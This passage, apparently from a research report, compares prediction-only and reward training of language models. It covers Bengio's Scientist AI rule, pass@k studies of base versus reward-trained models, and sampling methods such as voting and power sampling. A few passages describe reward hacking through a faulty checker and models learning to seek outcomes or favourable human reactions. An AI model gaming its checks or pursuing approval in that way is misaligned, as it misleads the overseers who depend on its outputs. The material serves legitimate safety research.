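As the researchers ran it, MaxRL is not prediction-only even under the broad definition, because it also lowers the probability of failed attempts. It subtracts the average gradient of all the attempts to reduce noise. That average is zero in expectation, so the subtraction barely changes the objective. In their implementation, which skips problems without a success, the method follows N − 1 terms of the series instead of N. Without the subtraction, every update would imitate accepted attempts, and the method would fit the broad definition. Whether a method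 lowers the probability of failed attempts is therefore a poor guide to what it teaches a model.

### What still separates the methods

If the mathematics is so similar, the important differences must lie elsewhere, such as in where the data come from. A fixed record contains people's solutions and mistakes. Expert iteration and reward training both create new data as the model improves, including attempts no person has written down. Both also depend on the model succeeding sometimes, because a solution with zero probability under the base model also has zero posterior probability.

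Training methods can also differ in what determines the score, even when they use the same learning algorithm. STaR and RLP score a chain of thought against existing data, whereas a trading agent's profit or a user's approval depends on what happens after the model acts.

A bad checker corrupts expert iteration as well as reward training. Suppose the checker in the example wrongly accepts B. Conditioning on acceptance then gives B a probability of 0.60, C 0.30 and D 0.10, so the most likely output is now a wrong solution. Training that is prediction-only in the broad sense is therefore also vulnerable to reward hacking. The posterior in Korbak's result is the probability that the base model would write a text, given that the text scores well. The example shows how this differs from the posterior Bengio wants, which is the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence.

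The methods also differ in how far they move the model from its starting point. In the four-attempt example, the model that conditions on success stays closest to the base model of all those that always succeed. A model that always produces D is no more accurate, but moves almost twice as far as measured by KL divergence. A KL penalty limits this movement only if the reference model stays fixed. If developers replace the reference with the newly trained model and train again, two rounds at β = 0.5 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.25, where the chance of success is 93%. Many rounds can therefore move a model far from where it started, even if each round has a strong penalty.

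### Applying the consequence-invariance test

Under consequence invariance, training must not favour a Predictor because of what its answers cause once people use them. Bengio and colleagues compare their Explainer's statements to the chains of thought in STaR and in Hu's work, but they don't apply the rule to those training methods. The classification in this table is an inference from how they word the rule.

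| Method | Source of the text the model learns from | What determines the score | Prediction-only? | Consistent with the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, imitation of human solutions | Existing record | No score | Strict sense | Yes |
| Expert iteration (STaR) | Model's accepted attempts | Recorded answers | Broad sense | Yes |
| Hidden-variable training (TRICE) | Model's accepted chains | Recorded answers | Broad sense in its basic form | Yes |
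| Flow-network training (Hu and colleagues) | Model's own chains | Base model's probability of chain and recorded answer | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training, RLP | Model's own chains | Recorded text | No | Yes |
| GRPO, MaxRL or FlowRL on mathematics | Model's own attempts | Known answers | No | Yes, by its wording |
| Reward training on human approval or live tasks | Model's own attempts | People's reactions, events in the world | No | No |

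Even pure text prediction breaks the rule if a company releases several models and keeps the one whose users stay subscribed longest.

RLP counts as prediction despite its name, because a chain of thought is rewarded only for helping to predict existing text. Bengio and colleagues allow something similar in their own design. They say that if a learned component chooses when to use tools, it should be judged by how much it improves the Predictor's training objective, not by its effect on the world.

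Reward training on mathematics passes for a less reassuring reason. The formal version of the rule covers only swaps between equally likely future outcomes. If a model publishes a stock tip every morning and gets a reward when the price rises, swapping "rises" and "falls" would change which model the training favours, so the method fails. No permitted swap can change the product of 17 and 24, so rewarding a model for answering 408 passes automatically, as does any reward that depends only on what the past already determines. Passing therefore does little to settle the worry that reward training makes a model pursue outcomes in general.

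Scientist AI has a separate requirement that only the Bayesian posterior over whether statements are true minimizes the training loss. Neither STaR nor reward training on mathematics meets it, because both give full credit to a false chain of thought that happens to end in the right number.

Simulated environments are harder to classify. Running a program against a fixed set of tests resembles checking a mathematics answer, but a developer might instead have the model send emails in a simulated office and score it on how the simulated colleagues respond. The wording of the rule might allow this because the model has not been deployed, even though it would be learning which actions produce reactions that score well. Bengio and colleagues' warning about training a Predictor on its own interactions seems to apply to the simulated office too. This kind of training is also the most relevant to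 long tasks.

### When a classifier of chess moves becomes a player

The 2025 Scientist AI paper contrasted a chess-playing AI, which has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier trained on log loss, which has no goal. In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic objected that one could easily train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality, and that anyone could then play chess with it by choosing its top-rated move each turn. The model is the same whether its output is called a rating or a move. The critic added that any language model can be described as merely predicting tokens, so we learn very little about a system from the fact that it has a harmless description.

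Bengio and colleagues accept part of this, writing that a system can be an agent even if the Predictor inside it is not. They answer the related objection that useful AI must act by separating the part that acts from the part that has to be honest. In the chess example, the preference for winning would be in a line of ordinary code that selects the highest rating. A person can read that line and change it. The classifier's training never favoured a rating because it helped to win a game.

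The last point holds only if the training data don't reintroduce the preference. Suppose developers train the classifier on an archive of other people's games, let it play, and add its games to the archive. If they add every game with its result, the model learns what tends to follow each move. The consequence rule allows this if the training happens in a later run. If they instead add only the wins and train the model to imitate the winning moves, they are using expert iteration. Each round is still ordinary prediction on a fixed file, but the loop as a whole selects for winning because choosing which games to keep has the same effect as a reward.

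The four-attempt example also supports the critic's point about outputs. Suppose a record contains many attempts by other people, in the same proportions as the base model's, with the checker's verdict written before each one. A model that predicts this record perfectly will, when given the verdict "correct", write C three-quarters of the time and D one-quarter of the time. Its training was prediction-only in the strict sense, yet its outputs match those of the ideal reward-trained model as β approaches zero. The proponents' case therefore depends on differences that don't appear on this problem, such as how each model behaves in situations unlike its training, which the mathematics of the two objectives can't determine.

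## How much of a reasoning model's skill is already in the model before reward training?

Reward training raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of open models that also went straight from prediction to reward training, shows the gap between base and reward-trained models at several sizes. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these models with the Qwen2.5 base models they came from. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

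| Parameters | GSM8K, base model | GSM8K, after rewards | MATH500, base model | MATH500, after rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.0% | 47.0% | 27.3% | 36.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 51.9% | 74.7% | 39.1% | 58.6% |
| 7 billion | 71.5% | 93.4% | 63.9% | 87.6% |
| 32 billion | 69.5% | 97.2% | 61.1% | 95.8% |

The largest base model scores slightly below the 7-billion-parameter one on both tests but outperforms it after reward training. The larger model is unlikely to have learned less mathematics, so its base score probably understates its ability.

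A base model's score also depends heavily on how researchers test it. Yue and colleagues measured the same 7-billion-parameter base model on MATH500 and got 34.5%, about 29 points lower than Venhoff and colleagues did. Yue's team sampled answers at random from a prompt with no examples, while Venhoff's team always took the most probable token and used a language model as the grader. Prompts, sampling and answer formats therefore account for part of any gap in pass@1. All these base models date from 2024, so the gap may differ for newer ones.

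### Giving the base model more attempts

A model that rarely solves a problem on a single attempt can still be likely to solve it at least once over many attempts. If it succeeds 1% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts.

Yue and colleagues used this to test whether reward training adds new abilities. In mathematics, they compared five models with reward-trained versions of each: Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. They used six tests, with up to 128 attempts per problem on most and 1,024 on two competition tests. They ran similar comparisons on three programming tests and two tests of mathematics problems with pictures.

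The reward-trained models scored higher than the base models in every comparison when each model had one attempt per problem. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

A two-problem example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose reward training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% but lowers it on a harder one from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@100 falls from 93% to 55%.

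Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
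| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on the test problems. The later training therefore mostly fit the model to those 2,000 training problems. This narrow training set might partly explain the decline in pass@256. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and each left pass@1 on the test problems more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

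Models also solved mostly the same problems before and after reward training. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its reward-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the reward-trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of them.

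Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the reward-trained model's solutions were under the base model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. The solutions looked like ones the base model would readily write. This evidence is weaker, because it covers only two problems and because a few decisive tokens can have little effect on an average. Suppose the base model gives ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1% instead of 50%. The solution's perplexity rises by only 4%, but the chance of writing that exact solution falls by a factor of about 10^17.

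By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored higher than its base model at every k, so these tests can detect a real expansion in the problems a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues note several limits of their study. Reward training directly from a base model is unstable for programming and visual problems, so for those they started from models that had already had further training. One of the programming models had begun as a distilled copy of DeepSeek-R1. In all the training, the model gave single answers, with no chance to act, see the result and try again. They also leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. Their run used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero's training.

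### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. A high pass@1024 on this test is therefore hard to interpret without looking at the reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) proposes CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. If a model gets the right answer 1% of the time but only a tenth of those answers come from sound reasoning, its pass@100 is 63% and its CoT-Pass@100 is under 10%.

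They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reward-trained version, on up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A smaller language model judged each chain of thought several times. Under pass@k, the base model overtook the reward-trained model as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@k, the reward-trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. On MATH500 and another competition test, the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, and the difference was small. On Minerva, reward training did not improve results.

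Yue and colleagues had checked some chains of thought by hand and found less of a problem with unsound reasoning. Of the hardest AIME questions that their 7-billion-parameter base model solved, five out of six had at least one sound solution, excluding one unclear case. That sample is tiny, but people checked it, whereas Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions with a model that they admit makes mistakes. That model was a distilled version of a DeepSeek reasoning model, so it might be more likely to accept solutions written in DeepSeek's style.

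Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone should improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's chains of thought are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time while unsound ones do so 10% of the time. The average score is then 0.26. Under GRPO, sound chains get an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones about −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though the verifier checks only the final answer.

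The same numbers also support simply imitating accepted attempts, which is prediction-only in the broad sense. Sound reasoning appears in 69% of attempts with a right answer, compared with 20% of all attempts. The argument therefore supports filtering attempts by their answers, but it doesn't show that rewards work better than imitation. Filtering this way also accepts some flawed reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model soon answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of its right answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

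### Longer training

The best-known evidence for longer reward training comes from ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL extended what a model could solve on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model did poorly. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL researchers saw new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similar long run on a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty. Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles. The large gain on puzzles fits the idea that reward training adds most where earlier training covered least. However, higher scores alone don't show that the starting model could never solve those puzzles, and that model had already learned from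 DeepSeek-R1.

*RL Grokking Recipe* tested a model on artificial programming problems designed to require strategies it hadn't learned. After reward training in stages, the model reached a full pass rate of 100% on one family of these problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that short training mostly brings out existing ability, and that long training can add a modest amount of new ability if the model has room to improve. The researchers looked at 29 school word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved 78% of them within eight attempts and all of them within 64. In another run, they continued training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

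### New skills made from old ones

A model might know every step of a solution and still be unable to put the steps together. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using invented functions that transform strings of letters. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles each letter. A model that knows both functions should be able to work out that g(f(abc)) is "ccbbaa", but it may never have practised applying one after the other.

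Yuan and colleagues first taught a model individual functions by next-token prediction, then used reward training. Rewards for single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. Rewards for combining two functions did, and the skill carried over to longer combinations that the model hadn't practised. It also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic skills.

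Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains, which is evidence against prediction-only training, at least in the broad sense. Yuan and colleagues also argue that pass@k curves cross only on tasks where the base model already does well, so there is little room for a new skill to show.

Other studies mostly agree that training problems have to combine skills if the model is to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained with rewards on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that needed both. When a problem needed an entirely new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough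 for combined tasks.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applied this to larger models by joining pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the other. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy after reward training on the pairs, compared with 40% after reward training on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

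*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied reward-trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and used arrangements of operations that were new to them. They learned shallow, balanced arrangements first and still struggled with some lopsided ones.

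### Experiments that control what the model has learned

When a commercial base model seems to gain a new skill from reward training, nobody outside the company can tell whether that skill was already in the training data. Several groups have therefore trained or prepared their own models, and their results differ.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings. If "ae" can shrink to "c" and "bc" can shrink to "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "a" in two steps. The data for prediction training contained only single steps, in randomly generated chains. In reward training, the model got a reward when it shrank a long string to a particular letter. Harder problems needed more single steps than fit in the 256-token limit, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as going straight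 from "bae" to "a".

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reward training, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts and reused them across problems. This is the clearest evidence that reward training can produce solutions practically out of the base model's reach. However, the token limit is what made these problems hard, and the base model might have solved more of them with the single steps it knew if it had been allowed longer answers.

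Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts, which counts as prediction-only training in the broad sense. The model improved faster at first than it did with reward training, but levelled off well below it on the hardest problems. It tried plenty of shortcuts, but many broke the rules. The verifier checked only the format and the final letter, so an attempt with an invalid step could still count as a success, and the model then learned to copy that step.

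They believe reward training did better because it compares successes with failures. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and three failures. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the step gets a total of −2. But imitating only the four successes should also make the step rarer, because it appears in half of all attempts and only a quarter of the successful ones. Including the failures may therefore have helped mainly by making the training signal less noisy. Comparing reward training with a method that imitates only fresh successes at every update, like the version of MaxRL without subtraction, would help settle this.

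The researchers repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it single simplifications by imitation. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reward training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a kind of shortcut that training had never required.

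Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random, then used reward training on longer puzzles. Versions taught only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60% accuracy and never developed the other method. The version taught both reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which puzzle.

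The number of new steps required may explain the difference. A shortcut differs from known steps in one place, so a model will occasionally produce it by chance and get a reward. To discover a whole new method, the model would have to take many unfamiliar steps in a row before getting any reward.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and tried reward training at different points. Reward training after 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at this early stage failed. Pass@32 also rose. It fell only when the model had first learned to imitate worked solutions, so Bansal and colleagues blame that stage for the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw.

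That explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues also used models that had gone straight from prediction training to reward training, and pass@k still fell behind. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to see the curves cross. Bansal and colleagues found that, on harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the prediction stage increased the benefit of reward training much more than using a model four times as large did.

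*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two views. In its controlled experiments, reward training raised pass@128 only if prediction training had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Standard mathematics tests usually don't meet the first condition, because base models' training data covers those topics heavily.

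The controlled studies thus give evidence that reward training produces new combinations and shortcuts, but not that it produces whole new methods. They also show that reward training depends heavily on prediction training. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that their model developed shortcuts only if its original data contained runs of several shrinking steps. The same number of steps scattered through the data wasn't enough.

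### Steering a base model

Venhoff and colleagues tried to bring out base models' skill without changing their parameters. They added vectors to the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. Each vector made the model more likely to take one kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. Between 5 and 15 vectors were enough for each model.

The reasoning model ran alongside the base model. Where the two predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to apply, and the base model generated the token. For the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, this steering closed about 76% of the accuracy gap on average while affecting only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Choosing the kind of step at random closed 20% to 28% of the gap in the two models tested, and using random vectors made the base model perform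 worse.

For models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 (distillation), the same method closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the result may instead be due to their vectors working less well for distilled models.

The steered base model still depends on a reward-trained model to select its next step, so its score isn't a prediction-only result. Knowing when to check a step or abandon an approach is also a large part of mathematical skill. For the two larger models, steering closed about 90% of the gap on school word problems but only 50% to 60% on MATH500, so the base models seem to lack more of the skill needed for harder problems. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, which left little room for the long chains of thought that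 R1-Zero developed.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives a more direct example of knowledge that a base model has but doesn't use. It describes a direction in a base model's activations that made a reasoning model go back and reconsider its work, but had no such effect in the base model itself.

### Present or usable

Some of the disagreement is about what "already in the model" means. In one sense, a skill is already there if the model gives a correct solution any probability above zero. This is a very weak condition, since a language model gives nearly every string some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a solution. The claim is only informative with a limit on the number of attempts. Even 1,024 failures in a row don't rule out a success rate of 0.2%.

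In the other sense, the model can produce a correct solution when someone needs one. The gap between the two senses depends on the task. If a proof checker or a good test suite can pick out the right attempt, a 1% success rate may be good enough, though it takes a few hundred attempts. Some sampling methods can also recover part of the skill without further training. If nobody can check the answers, or if each attempt takes hours or affects the world, a 1% success rate is nearly useless.

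Improvements in individual steps can also add up to what looks like a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so its pass@1024 is 0.6%. If training raises each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 60% of the time on a single attempt. The base model could already do every step but almost never produced the full solution, so researchers could reasonably describe the training as either reweighting old steps or creating a new skill.

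A developer who wants to avoid rewards needs another way to raise the probability of correct solutions. The high pass@k of base models suggests that prediction training supplies much of what a model needs to solve mathematics problems and write short programs. There is less reason to think this about problems that combine many skills, because a base model may almost never produce a complete solution that a checker would accept.

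## Can more computation at answer time replace reward training?

If a base model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, a developer who wants to avoid reward training can instead use more computation on each question. A program can take a majority vote over many attempts, have a judge pick the best one, or sample in a way that favours text to which the model assigns high probability. These methods don't change the model's parameters, so a model trained only to predict remains prediction-only in the strict sense.

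### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, means sampling several chains of thought and returning the most common final answer. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote of 5 attempts is then right 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 is right 85% of the time. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 15%. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong, and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that concentrating on existing answers can't fix such questions.

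In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO). Averaged over the four years, the base model scored 10.0% with one attempt and 16.7% with a vote among 16 attempts. The reward-trained model scored 19.3% and 25.8%, respectively. Voting thus closed about 70% of the gap between the base model and the reward-trained model's single attempt, but the gain was only eight problems, and there was no gain in one of the four years.

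*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with reward training on the easier MATH500 test. A vote among 16 answers from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9%, and one answer from a reward-trained version scored 78.5%. With two other base models, voting scored 3 and 7 points lower than one answer from the reward-trained version.

Voting works best for short answers that match exactly, but two correct programs or proofs rarely have the same text. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, instead have the model write several chains of thought and then a single answer, choosing tokens that are probable after all of the chains. On code, this gave the best results of the methods they compared, and in mathematics it came close to voting. Their models already wrote a separate reasoning segment before answering, so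 the result may not hold for a pure base model.

### Choosing the best of N attempts

In best-of-N selection, a judge scores N attempts and a program returns the highest-scoring one. If the judge is exact, the chance of success is pass@N, the chance that at least one of the N attempts is correct. Sampling until an exact checker accepts an answer gives the same results as ideal reward training with a KL penalty that approaches zero. But reward training does the search once, during training, while best-of-N repeats it for every question.

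A harder problem needs both more attempts and a more accurate judge. Suppose the judge accepts every correct attempt and 1% of wrong ones.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of a success | Share of accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | 92% |
| 1% | about 300 | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 9% |

More attempts make the judge more likely to accept at least one answer, but they don't change the last column. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude that an imperfect verifier limits accuracy no matter how much computation is used. They studied two sets of programming problems with incomplete tests, where a model's false positive rate was strongly correlated with its single-attempt accuracy. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below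 10.

When a judge gives graded scores, results can get worse as N grows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves this for a worst case. If a bad answer has probability 3/N under the base model, it will appear among N attempts at least 95% of the time. Because the answer is so rare, the judge can badly overrate it with little effect on the judge's average error. A judge with a root-mean-square error of ε can be wrong about it by as much as ε√(N/3). With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, that error is 0.09 when N is 10 and 0.91 when N is 1,000. In the proof, the loss compared with the best possible choice is at least about 0.17ε√N.

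On a hard problem, the system needs many attempts to find a rare good answer, but those attempts will also include equally rare bad answers that the judge overrates.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use neither a judge nor a vote. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives to a complete text x, which is the product of its token probabilities. They aim to sample from

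q(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α,

where the sum covers all possible texts. They mostly use α = 4, so a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

A common shortcut is to lower the temperature, which raises each next-token distribution to the power α separately. The two methods give different results. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model asked for 2 + 2 starts by planning 40% of the time and guessing 60%. It answers 4 with probability 0.95 after planning and 0.55 after guessing.

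| Complete text | Base model | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, answer 4 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plan, answer 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guess, answer 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guess, answer 5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 71% | 74% | 86% |

Guessing is the more likely first step, so lowering the temperature makes the model guess more often. The power distribution instead favours planning, because planning leads to the single most probable text.

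Nobody can add up p(x)^α over all possible texts. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two texts at a time:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program divides p(x)^α for the new text by the same quantity for the old one, and corrects for how readily the model proposes each. It accepts the new text with a probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio is above 1.
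4. After ten such rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

In the 2 + 2 example, suppose the base model proposes whole texts at its normal temperature. The correction then cancels one factor of p, which leaves the cube of the new text's probability divided by the current text's. For a move from "guess, answer 5" to "plan, answer 4", this is (0.38/0.27)³, or 2.8, so the program always accepts the move. It accepts the reverse move 36% of the time.

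Karan and Du compared the method to versions of the same models trained with GRPO. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
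| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO in mathematics and science and beat it on code. However, the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, so the code results don't show what reward training on code would achieve. Sampling at low temperature, which takes no extra computation, accounts for more than half of GRPO's gain in mathematics. Power sampling also beat GRPO on all three tests with a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. But that model had already been trained beyond prediction, so its results don't show what prediction training alone can achieve. GRPO had also lowered the model's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

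### Harder problems and faster samplers

Zhang and colleagues tried the same sampler on newer models with longer answers. On MATH500, it closed only 18% to 27% of the gap between three base models and their reward-trained versions. They measured the gap from the base models' scores at a reduced temperature of 0.6, which explains part of the difference from the earlier results. But Karan and Du's sampler closed 61% and 70% of the gap for the two Qwen models even when the gap was measured from low-temperature scores. Stronger reward training in the newer comparison may explain much of the remaining difference.

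On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. Over the 120 problems, the 4-billion-parameter base model scored 10.9% with power sampling and 9.9% with ordinary sampling. An 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 20.0% to 16.7% on the 2024 problems and barely changed on those from 2025. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition doubled to 13%. Repetitive text is often very probable under a language model, so a sampler that favors probable text may produce more of it.

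Forcing the smaller base model to begin with "Alright", the reward-trained model's usual first word, took much less computation and worked better, raising its score from 10.0% to 13.2%. But a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut the score to 4.5%, even though the reward-trained model uses the word often. The base model's uncertainty was a good guide to where the two models would diverge, but choosing the right token at those places was hard.

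Sharpening helps only if correct attempts tend to be more probable than wrong ones. As α increases, the log-odds of a correct attempt change at a rate equal to the average log probability of correct attempts minus that of wrong attempts. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this difference to determine when sharpening helps or harms. For example, suppose three correct chains of thought each have probability 0.2, one wrong chain has probability 0.3, and many very improbable wrong chains make up the rest. With α = 4, the total probability of a correct answer falls from 60% to 37%.

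A majority vote without sharpening would have got that question right. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that sharpening before a vote lowered scores in seven of nine comparisons, by up to 18.5 points. Scores sometimes fell even though sharpening made correct attempts more common overall, because the leading wrong answer gained even more.

Other researchers have made the sampler faster. Ji and colleagues estimate how promising each candidate token is from a few sampled continuations. In the slowest case, this cut the time per question from 2.5 minutes to about 13 seconds, with slightly higher accuracy. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates many texts in parallel and reports running 7 to 40 times as fast as the original loop. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting where the model is uncertain.

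Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that these samplers actually sample from the power distribution. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Power-SMC scored 70.6%, and a simple search that kept the most probable partial texts every 64 tokens scored 70.0%. They then used reinforcement learning, with the model's own log probability as the reward, to match the power distribution more closely. The base model collapsed into overly short answers, which have an advantage because each extra token lowers a text's probability. An instruction-trained version avoided the collapse and scored 78.4%, slightly above Power-SMC's 76.9%. For base models, the method seems to work partly because the samplers don't match the power distribution closely.

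### What the extra computation costs

Karan and Du estimate that their loop generates about ST²/(4B) tokens to produce an answer of T tokens, where S is the number of rewrites per block and B is the block size. Their MATH500 answers averaged 679 tokens, so the loop generated about 6,000 tokens per answer, or 8.8 times as many as a single attempt. Because the total grows with the square of the answer's length, a 30,000-token chain of thought would require nearly 12 million tokens at the same settings, about 390 times as many as writing it once.

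In the AIME experiments, which used harder questions, the base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the reward-trained model's averaged 6,504. The amount of computation given below for power sampling is an estimate from the formula, with the 512-token blocks that Zhang and colleagues used.

| Method | Tokens per question | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, one attempt | 3,200 | 10% |
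| Base model, power sampling | about 52,000 | 11% |
| Base model, vote of 16 | 52,000 | 17% |
| Base model, 16 attempts and an exact checker | 52,000 | 30% |
| Reward-trained model, one attempt | 6,500 | 19% |
| Reward-trained model, vote of 16 | 104,000 | 26% |
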